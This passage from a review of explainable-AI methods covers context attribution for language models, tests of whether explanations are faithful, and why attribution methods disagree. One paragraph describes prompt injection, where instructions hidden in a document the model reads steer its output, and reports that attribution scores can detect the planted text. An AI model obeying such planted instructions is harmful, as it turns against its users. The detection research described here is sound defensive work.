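|---|---|---|
| Removing one source at a time | 101 | No |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | No |
| SPEX | about 20,000 | Yes |
| ProxySPEX | about 1,300 to 5,300 in the tests | Yes |

Averaged over four data sets, ProxySPEX's fidelity was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a lasso fitted to the same runs. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs after the lasso had stopped. SHAP values predicted the effects of random removals far worse, with an R² below zero, so a constant would have predicted better. The question-answering tests used small Llama models, but the paper's main text and appendix name different versions.

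ProxySPEX works less well when a group of input features matters but its smaller subsets don't. Butler and colleagues also acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores, and a list of 200 interactions is not a short explanation.

### What a score establishes

A high score means that the model would have been less likely to write the same words without the passage. It doesn't show how the model used the passage. Suppose a leaflet states that a drug is safe except in pregnancy, and the model writes that the drug is safe. The leaflet's sentence would score highly whether or not the model had taken the exception into account. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it, and note that a passage the model has misread belongs only to the first group.

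The distinction makes the scores useful for detecting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of successful attacks. In one exception, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise a Wikipedia article on Tupper Lake in New York. The article's own sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire scored highest, and the model still refused after the planted text was removed.

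Interactions don't show how a model used its input either. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. It answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the strongest negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but a model that had misread the question might depend on the same four words.

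Low scores are also ambiguous. A passage may score zero because it is irrelevant, because another passage repeats it, or because the model learned the same fact in training. To study the last case, Trinh and colleagues trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Three of the six passages for each question came from this collection, and the other three came from texts the models had not seen. For each method, the overlap between the passage rankings before and after this training was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means no change. When they adapted the scores to identify which passages came from the training texts, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

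They call the changed rankings unfaithful because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact. But the trained model may depend less on the passage, in which case a lower score is behaviourally faithful. The result is a stronger objection to using the scores as citations, because a reader who wants to check an answer needs the supporting passage even if the model could have answered without it.

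*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* approached the same question with classifiers trained to detect whether an answer came from memory or the context. According to this 2026 study, models relied on the context 87.1% of the time when either source would have been enough. If that is right, a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model answered from memory.

### Long contexts

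Long prompts take more compute per run and contain more sources to test. *TracLLM* (2025) searches a long context in rounds for the texts that contribute most to the output, which avoids computing Shapley values for every text in the context. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that TracLLM still takes hundreds of seconds per response and that ContextCite performs poorly on long contexts. AttnTrace uses the model's attention weights, so it needs access to the model's internals.

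Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that one can estimate the effect of removing each token alone without needing more runs for longer prompts. Their method represents each token's removal as a number from 0 (present) to 1 (removed) and calculates how the output begins to change as each number increases. It then estimates the curvature of that response by changing all the numbers at once in random directions. For an error of about ε, the number of runs is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, and they proved that no method with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better.

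The guarantee holds only if the higher-order parts of the response shrink quickly, a condition Liaw and colleagues call stability. They found behaviour consistent with it in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current standards. The method also requires the model's gradients, and each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. Even precisely estimating the effect of removing one source doesn't solve the problem of repeated sources, because removing only one of two duplicate documents has no effect.

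### Reasoning models

ContextCite can also miss the source of a statement when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose a model reads that a man was born in 1990, writes "He was born in 1990", and then writes "He is 34 years old". When ContextCite scores the second sentence, it deletes parts of the context but leaves the model's first sentence in place. That sentence still gives the birth year, so the original passage may get a score near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it becomes more serious when the model writes hundreds of sentences of reasoning before its answer.

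In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) score how much each generated piece of text depends on the prompt and on everything written before it, then multiply the shares along each path. If a sentence about a person's age takes 90% of its score from an earlier sentence about their birth, and that sentence takes 80% of its score from a passage in the prompt, the passage gets 72% through that path. They report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces sources backwards in a similar way through conversations with AI agents. When ContextCite supplied the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, this tracing raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%.

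*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning steps depend on one another. Its method, AttriCoT, needs only log-probabilities, and the number of runs grows linearly with the number of reasoning steps. On five data sets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's rankings predicted the effects of altering steps better than the alternatives did.

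All these scores concern reasoning the model has already written. If the passage had been missing from the prompt, the model might have reasoned differently and still reached the same answer. Testing this would require generating many new responses without the passage.

### Models reached only through an interface

ContextCite doesn't need a model's weights, but it needs the probability of a chosen response, which a company's interface may not provide. An analyst could estimate that probability by sampling answers and counting how often the original one appears. This is feasible only for very short answers, because a long one would almost never recur word for word. Even for a short answer, measuring a probability near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 samples, so 32 removals would require about 12,800 runs.

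Another way to explain a closed model is to explain an open model that gives similar answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested this by removing sentences from yes/no questions and comparing the effects across pairs of models. The median agreement between attributions was 0.451, and in every pair the models' attributions agreed less than their predictions did. When the study removed single words, agreement fell to 0.168. Two models can give the same answer while depending on different parts of the text, so an open model's attributions are weak evidence about a closed one.

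*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) proposes a surrogate trained on the closed model's own outputs, which might do better. One of the paper's tests checks whether the surrogate ranks the user's question above the background text, and another compares the surrogate's scores for sentences in the response with Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of how informative they are. A surrogate could pass both by giving high scores to sentences that look important, even if the closed model depended on others.

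## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Researchers can't check an explanation of a black box against a known answer, because if they knew which features the model relied on, they wouldn't need a method to estimate them. Instead, they test for properties that a faithful explanation should have. For example, it should name features whose removal changes the output, and it should stay much the same when the input barely changes. An unfaithful explanation can pass any of these tests, and some of the tests penalize correct explanations.

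### Convincing people and describing the model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives two extreme cases in which the two differ. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If an analyst instead asked people which features they would use themselves and presented their answers as the model's reasons, the explanation would be fully convincing but have nothing to do with the model.

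Even if an explanation measurably helps users, it may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights don't reflect how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness shouldn't use people's opinions of the explanation. It shouldn't use the correct answers either, because a good method must also explain the model's mistakes.

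They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. For the toy lender, whose score is 0.2 + 0.6 × I × D, the statement "high income adds 0.6 points" is correct for applicants with low debt and wrong for everyone else.

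Most tests rely on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg state but don't necessarily endorse. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this because different sorting algorithms put a list in the same order by different steps. A test that compares only inputs and outputs can therefore support at most behavioural faithfulness, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of reasoning. Another assumption is that each part of the input contributes independently, which is false for the toy lender.

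### Fidelity and its loopholes

If an explanation is itself a model, such as a small tree, an analyst can run it and measure its fidelity. A high score means that the explanation predicts the model's outputs on the tested inputs. The two may still use different features, as with the toy lender and its postcode copy.

Other explanations need a conversion step before they predict anything, and the prediction can depend more on that step than on the explanation. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja studied explanations that describe an image model in terms of concepts, such as colours and object parts. They tested existing fidelity measures by making the explanations progressively more random, which should lower the score. One measure, which trains a conversion network with about a million parameters, gave 9% agreement with the model for an explanation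 that should have scored perfectly and 97.6% for a completely random one. Another measure ignores the importance of each concept, so it still gave 100% after Kumar and Ahuja replaced the importances with random numbers.

Their own measure uses a weighted sum with nothing to train. When the importances were random, the sum's top answer still matched the model's 97.5% of the time, but its rank correlation with the model's scores for all possible answers fell from 1 to 0.13. So agreement on the top answer is a weak test even when the conversion is simple.

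If the explanation is text, experimenters can give it to a person or a second model and ask them to predict the original model's answer. Lyu and colleagues warn that the text may reveal the answer. For example, a reader told that "the application failed because the score was below 0.5" can predict the answer perfectly without learning why the score was low.

### Deletion and insertion

The most common way to test a feature attribution is to remove the features it ranks as important and see how the output changes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes two versions for images. In the deletion test, the analyst replaces features with baseline values, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the output after each replacement. If the ranking is good, the output should fall early, leaving a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the highest-ranked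 features first, so a large area is better.

The table shows both tests for the toy lender's applicant with a high income, low debt and a postcode in the district, who scores 0.8. The baseline sets all three features to 0.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, postcode | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5 |
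| Income, postcode, debt | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Postcode, income, debt | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3 |

The ranking that puts postcode above debt gets the best possible deletion score, because once income is removed the model's score is 0.2 regardless of the order of the remaining features. The insertion test detects this error but can't distinguish between the two rankings that contain an error. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does, puts the three rankings in the right order.

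Both tests use only the ranking of the features, so they can't check the size of an attribution. Comparing an attribution directly with the change in score can also mislead. Removing income alone lowers the applicant's score by 0.6, but income's Shapley value against the same baseline is 0.3. Both numbers are correct, because the Shapley value also counts the orders in which income is added before debt and contributes nothing. No list of three weights could match every removal, because removing income, removing debt and removing both each lower the score by 0.6.

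Some tests do use the sizes of attributions. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one, faithfulness correlation, which removes sets of features and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the removed features' attributions. Over all eight subsets of the toy lender's features, the Shapley values get 0.82. This is the highest correlation that any set of three weights can achieve, so the shortfall from 1 reflects the limits of weighted sums, but a reader who sees only the 0.82 can't rule out an error in the attribution.

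Two other standard measures can contradict each other. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the features an explanation selects, and sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else. A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. If an explanation of the 0.8 output selects only income, both drops are 0.6, so it gets the best possible result on comprehensiveness and the worst on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes such conflicts as a practical problem for developers and auditors, who may have to choose one criterion.

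The result also depends on the baseline. An applicant with a high income and high debt scores 0.2, and with the all-zero baseline the score stays at 0.2 whichever features the analyst removes, so every ranking gets the same result. With a baseline of all ones, replacing debt raises the score to 0.8, which clearly shows that debt is the feature that matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the choice of baseline heavily affected how attribution methods ranked on insertion and deletion for images. A baseline that removes more information also tends to produce images less like the training data, so the analyst has to balance removing information against keeping the images similar to the training data.

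With so many choices, the results often conflict. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) compares insertion and deletion with two other removal tests and finds that the tests usually rank the same methods differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. The 2026 paper recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This makes it harder to pick a test that makes a method look good, but it doesn't determine which test is right.

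### When the test repeats the method

A removal test favours explanation methods that remove features in the same way. For example, one test in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) hides each feature alone, measures how much the output falls, and correlates the ranking of these falls with the ranking of an explanation's scores. A method that uses the same falls as its scores would get a perfect 1 on any model, because the test repeats its calculation. The study's deletion test removes one fixed-size stretch of the signal at a time, to avoid favouring methods that work at a particular resolution.

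The same problem arises with language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which scores features by setting them to zero, should in theory do best on any insertion or deletion test that measures how much the prediction's probability changes. The study instead measures how often the predicted class flips, which may reduce this advantage.

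A faithfulness test can be circular, supporting an attribution because both remove features in the same way. Suppose an insertion test starts from the average score of 0.35 and uses the version of the toy lender's records in which postcode always matches income. If the analyst fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, adding income raises the expected score to 0.5, while adding postcode leaves it at 0.35. This agrees with interventional Shapley values, which give postcode no credit. If the analyst fills them in from matching records, adding either feature raises the expected score to 0.5. This agrees with conditional Shapley values, which give postcode and income equal credit.

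A method can also optimise its test score directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* presents an explainer that searches for rankings with the best insertion and deletion curves, so a high score on those curves shows that the search succeeded. The study therefore also varies how the test alters images and measures the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class, although this measure is still a removal test.

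A shared method of removal is appropriate if it matches a change the user cares about. Someone who wants to know what a language model would write without a particular document should test the explanation by deleting that document. For photographs and credit records, "without this feature" has no obvious meaning. The test then has the same problem with off-data inputs, since a half-grey photograph may change the output because it is unlike the training data, not because the grey patches hid anything important.

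### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this problem with a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). In every training and test image, they replaced the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images, which now resembled its training data. The attribution method scored better if accuracy fell further.

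On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network was 76.68% accurate. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall without retraining therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network, rather than from lost information.

Three common gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, looked effective without retraining, but with retraining they were worse than a random choice at finding informative pixels. Two others, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine gradients from several noisy copies of the image, did far better than chance. The benchmark didn't include LIME or SHAP. It also required a lot of computation. The experiments, including a variant that kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, involved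 training five networks on each of 540 altered data sets, or 2,700 in total.

A more basic limitation of ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one the attributions describe. If postcode always matches income in the lender's records, a model retrained without income can use postcode instead and lose no accuracy. Income would then seem unimportant under ROAR, although the original formula depends on it. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels of removal, because accuracy should fall sharply once all the redundant features are gone.

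Their validation experiment has a related weakness. They created data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the answer, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the other 12 first. As they removed features in this order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone, which they took as the correct result. But all 16 features contained a shared source of noise, so a linear model could use the 12 to cancel noise in the other four. If the original model did this, it relied on the 12, and the early fall in accuracy correctly reflected that. Retraining measures which features carry information about the answer, but a model may also use other features.

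Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution method's ROAR score can improve even when its maps gain no information about the model. They blurred the maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet one kind of blur improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. Results were similar for ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such distortions.

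The reason seems to be the shape of the removed region. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so a network can work around scattered gaps but not around one large hole. Song and colleagues removed half the area of bird photographs at random. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. In the original benchmark, Hooker and colleagues noticed that the winning methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Some of the winners' advantage may therefore have come from the shape of the holes.

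### Stability under small changes

In a stability test, the analyst adds a little noise to an input without removing anything, computes the explanation again and measures how much it has changed. If the explanation changes a lot while the output stays the same, two people in nearly the same position could get different reasons for the same decision.

An explanation method can be perfectly stable without being faithful, for example by giving every applicant the same explanation whatever the model. A faithful explanation also sometimes has to change abruptly between similar applicants. Suppose the toy lender counts any debt below £5,000 as low. Two applicants with low incomes, one owing £4,999 and the other £5,001, both score 0.2. A high income would raise the first applicant's score by 0.6 and leave the second's unchanged, so faithful accounts of their options must differ.

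A small audit of malnutrition models in Madagascar shows how a useless explanation can score well on stability. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, used 253 records and tested explanations for 30 of them. SHAP explanations of a boosted-tree model had the highest stability score, 0.978 out of 1, but some of them assigned zero to every feature. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added a tiny constant to each value. This turned every all-zero explanation into equal shares for all 83 features, so any two of them matched exactly.

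The audit averages stability and a fidelity score into a single "Trust Score". Ralinirina and colleagues describe fidelity as high if removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but their formula gives 1 when the prediction doesn't move. LIME's top three features for a neural network scored 0.984, which by the formula means that removing them changed the prediction by an average of 1.6%. The researchers interpret this score as evidence that the three features are important. Under this formula, an explanation gets a higher Trust Score for selecting features that hardly affect the prediction.

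Another check is to replace the model's weights with random numbers, which should change the explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* notes that some methods for images still produce coherent, plausible pictures when the weights are random, so those pictures can't be good evidence about the trained model.

### Explaining a model that people can already read

Researchers can check explanations of a glass-box model against the model itself. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used one to test three explainers in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. Their data came from 442,067 people in a 2022 American health survey, and the models predicted who reported having had a heart attack. Their glass-box model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and some terms for pairs of features,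 so anyone can read the importance of each term directly from the model.

The researchers ran KernelSHAP and LIME on this model and compared the results with its exact importances. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The last column below converts τ into the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

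| Explainer | Model it explained | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | Glass-box | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | Glass-box | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME, at any sample size | Glass-box | about 0.63 | 81% |
| TreeSHAP, 10,000 samples | Boosted trees | 0.884 | 94% |

TreeSHAP explained a different model from the glass-box model, so its figure isn't a clean test. The two models made very similar predictions but may have weighted the features differently.

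Bin Tareaf and colleagues report a Jaccard index of 0.45 for LIME, which suggests that it found about six of the ten strongest features and missed about four. The index is the number of features that appear in both top tens divided by the number that appear in either. Six shared features would give 6/14, or 0.43, and five would give only 0.33. LIME therefore did slightly better than the paper's text states, which is that it misidentified roughly half of the ten.

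The comparison is about importance across the whole population, not explanations of individual predictions. The paper doesn't define "samples", but they are probably the people whose explanations the researchers averaged. If so, KernelSHAP's improvement from 25 to 500 samples mostly shows that a larger group represents the population better, not that one person's explanation needs hundreds of samples. Errors in individual explanations could also cancel in the average.

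The answer key also suits KernelSHAP better than LIME. For a model that only adds up a contribution from each feature, the exact interventional Shapley values are those contributions minus their averages, provided that KernelSHAP explains the sum rather than the probability calculated from it. LIME's standard coefficients instead compare the model's output when a feature is inside a range of values with its output when the feature is outside that range. Some of LIME's shortfall may therefore come from measuring a different quantity, which would explain why more samples didn't help. LIME also received categories, such as the respondent's state, as integer codes. If the software treated these as ordinary numbers, it would have grouped states whose codes happened to be close.

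Even so, someone who used LIME to find this model's ten strongest features would get about four wrong, and the model is much simpler than a neural network. KernelSHAP did better, but that is weaker evidence in its favour, because the model is mostly a sum and so has few of the interactions that make Shapley values hard to interpret. By planting a false cue in the training data, researchers can also test explanations against a known answer in models that nobody can read.

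### How often do people check?

Researchers often claim to test faithfulness, but they rarely define what an explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 conference papers and found that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 17% proposed a new evaluation measure. Only 11% formally defined an explanation's objective, and 11% included a user study.

These percentages describe what the papers claim, not how good their tests are. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers by answering 20 yes/no questions about each. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, which is compatible with an accuracy of about 70% to 96%. They left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so the 11% applies to machine-learning research rather than to all work on explanations.

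In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, eight (23.5%) hadn't checked faithfulness or had assumed it. Respondents could choose several answers, and the most common check, at 44.1%, was to compare explanations with expert knowledge. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. An expert may reject an accurate explanation because the model has learned a bad rule, or accept a false one because it matches medical textbooks. Sanity checks were used by 38.2% and quantitative measures by 35.3%. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality had been a difficulty for 44.1%.

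Even if the sample were random, eight people out of 34 would be consistent with anywhere from about 12% to 40% of a larger group. All 34 had direct experience with explanation methods. About three quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately, but users of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, with its random words and punctuation marks, could truthfully say the same.

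## Why do methods disagree about the same prediction?

Two explanation methods often rank the features differently for the same prediction, and sometimes give the same feature opposite signs. Much of this disagreement arises because each method fits a simple function to the model using its own set of inputs and its own measure of error. Both results can be correct, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful.

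### How much do methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by interviewing 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one said the sizes of the numbers weren't comparable between methods, because LIME's are regression coefficients and SHAP's are shares of a total. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

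The researchers turned these answers into measures of agreement. Suppose that two explanations of a credit score list the following top four features, with signs for the direction of the effect:

- Explanation A: debt (−), income (+), age (+), savings (+)
- Explanation B: debt (−), income (−), savings (+), postcode (−)

| Measure | Share of the top features that have | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | a place in both lists | 3/4 |
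| Sign agreement | a place in both lists and the same sign | 2/4 |
| Rank agreement | the same position in both lists | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same position and the same sign | 1/4 |

Two other measures, rank correlation and the share of pairs in the same order, compare the rankings of any features the user chooses.

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and three other methods that use gradients, the slopes of the model's output. Vanilla gradients are the slopes at the input itself, SmoothGrad averages the slopes over noisy copies of the input, and Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. The models predicted COMPAS risk categories, German credit risk, the topics of news articles and the contents of photographs.

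For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for at least some defendants. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while the correlation was 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

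Some of these measures are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. The COMPAS data have seven features, so any two lists of the top five share at least three, and random lists share 71% of their features on average. The study counts feature agreement below 75% as a non-trivial disagreement, a threshold barely above the chance level. Rank agreement is much stricter, because a feature that moves from third to fourth place counts as a complete mismatch. Krishna and colleagues found slightly less disagreement when they gave partial credit for nearby positions.

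### How people choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, 12 of whom had also been interviewed, five pairs of strongly conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. Their main reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP were suited to tabular data (23%).

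Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them by personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on ad hoc rules or were unsure, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 participants.

Choosing between explanations by intuition can hide a fault in the model. One interviewee had seen two explanations of a loan denial. Bankruptcy counted towards the denial in the first and against it in the second, and the interviewee would trust the prediction only with the first, which looked sensible. But if the model had learned to treat bankruptcy as a good sign, the second explanation would be the useful one, because it would reveal the fault.

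### Eight methods, one task

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju offered an account of why the methods disagree. They proved that eight popular methods all perform local function approximation. Each method has a neighbourhood Z, which is a set of altered inputs around the one being explained, and a measure of error ℓ. It returns

g* = the function g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g) over Z

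where G is a class of simple functions. For all eight methods, G contains weighted sums of the features, and the weights are the explanation. A measure of error qualifies only if it is zero exactly when f and g match throughout the neighbourhood. For methods that compare slopes, f and g may still differ by a constant.

An example shows how much the neighbourhood and the error matter. Suppose a lender's score depends on savings (S) and income (I), both scaled from 0 to 1:

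score = 2S − S² + 0.5 × I

Savings raise the score steeply at first and hardly at all near the top. The last column gives the attribution for savings for an applicant with savings of 0.9 and an income of 1, using a baseline of zero. Every method attributes 0.5 to income.

| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | Error (squared) | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | Copies with almost no noise | Gap between slopes | 0.20 |
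| SmoothGrad | Copies with bell-curve noise | Gap between slopes | 0.20 |
| C-LIME | Copies with bell-curve noise | Gap between outputs | 0.20 |
| Gradient × Input | The end of the line from zero to the input | Gap between slopes along the line | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | The whole line from zero to the input | Gap between slopes along the line | 0.99 |
| LIME | Copies with random features set to zero, mostly close ones | Gap between outputs | 0.99 |
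| KernelSHAP | The same kind of copies, with Shapley weights | Gap between outputs | 0.99 |
| Occlusion | Copies with one feature set to zero | Gap between the fall in output and the weight | 0.99 |

C-LIME is the simplified version of LIME that Agarwal and colleagues studied. The version of LIME in the table sets missing features to zero, unlike LIME's default software for tabular data.

Vanilla gradients rank income above savings, while KernelSHAP ranks savings above income. Both are correct because they measure different things. A small increase in savings would raise the score at a rate of only 0.20, but losing all the savings would lower it by 0.99 points. An applicant deciding whether to save more needs the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change. KernelSHAP compares the applicant's current savings with zero, so it shows how much those savings have contributed to the score.

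Han and colleagues found a similar division in a neural network that predicted life expectancy. SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients produced similar explanations, while LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient × Input formed a second group whose explanations resembled one another. This agrees with part of the earlier study, in which SmoothGrad closely matched vanilla gradients on the COMPAS data and integrated gradients matched Gradient × Input.

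The grouping explains less of the disagreement on news articles, where KernelSHAP's rank correlation with the other five methods averaged only 0.11, although three of them belong to its group. Sampling error may have contributed, because a sentence has far more subsets of words than KernelSHAP can test, but Krishna and colleagues used large samples.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the model is itself simple. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function in G can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation g* fits the neighbourhood that produced it, its largest error in some other neighbourhood of the same input is at least d.

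The proof starts from the worst input, the one among all possible inputs where g* is furthest from the model. The error there is at least d, because every function in G has a worst-case error of at least d. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to the worst input. Since the line includes the worst input, the largest error of g* on it is at least d.

For the savings part of the lender's score, 2S − S², the best straight line over the whole range is S + 0.125, which is off by at most 0.125. The tangent line at S = 0.9 is very accurate near that point, but it predicts 0.81 for someone with no savings, when the correct value is 0.

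The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the largest error in the new neighbourhood, not the average, and that neighbourhood may include inputs nobody cares about. It shows that no single method is best for every purpose, but one method may still be better than another for a stated purpose.

An experiment with the life-expectancy network showed why users have to decide what an explanation is for before choosing a method. Han and colleagues altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient × Input did best when they set those features to zero, but SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients did best when they added noise instead.

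### Advice for choosing a method

Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, which they call model recovery. If the model is already a weighted sum, a method should return that weighted sum. They recommend different methods for different kinds of data:

- For continuous features, use SmoothGrad, vanilla gradients or C-LIME, which return the true weights. Integrated gradients and Gradient × Input also qualify after a change that removes the multiplication by the feature's value.
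- For yes/no features, use LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion, since slopes have no meaning there.
- For other discrete features, such as counts, design a new method, because none of the eight qualifies.

They don't recommend on/off methods for continuous features because such methods can miss how the output changes between the two values. Suppose a model's output is sin(πx), which is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1. For an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, switching x off, from 1 to 0, doesn't change the output, so LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion all give x a weight of zero.

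Model recovery is a reasonable check, but it favours explanations that report slopes over those that report contributions. Suppose a model is 0.5 × income + 0.3 × savings, and an applicant has an income of 0.2 and savings of 0.9. Income has the larger slope (0.5 against 0.3), but savings makes the larger contribution relative to zero (0.27 against 0.10). Only the slopes count as recovering the model, although the contributions describe this applicant's score just as accurately. The advice also gives no single choice for a table that mixes different kinds of feature, such as the COMPAS data, which include age, sex and number of prior offences.

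Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement between methods was similar or stronger for neural networks compared with logistic regression, and proposed that complex models might lead methods to produce "differently false explanations". That may happen, but as the same example shows, methods can also disagree about a simple weighted sum without any of their explanations being false.

### When is disagreement evidence of a fault?

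Disagreement between two methods is evidence of a fault only if they estimate the same quantity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then comparing how they remove features. Integrated gradients and SHAP may rank features differently because they use different baselines, but if two runs of integrated gradients with identical settings rank them differently, the method is unstable.

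Even a single method can reverse its ranking when its settings change. With a baseline of zero, KernelSHAP gives the applicant 0.99 for savings and 0.50 for income. With a baseline of 0.5 for both, it gives 0.24 and 0.25, so income ranks first. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from satellite radar images, counts such differences as part of the disagreement problem and treats strong disagreement as a warning not to trust a single explanation without further checks. This is sensible even when every explanation is correct, because a reader who sees only one may misunderstand which question it answers.

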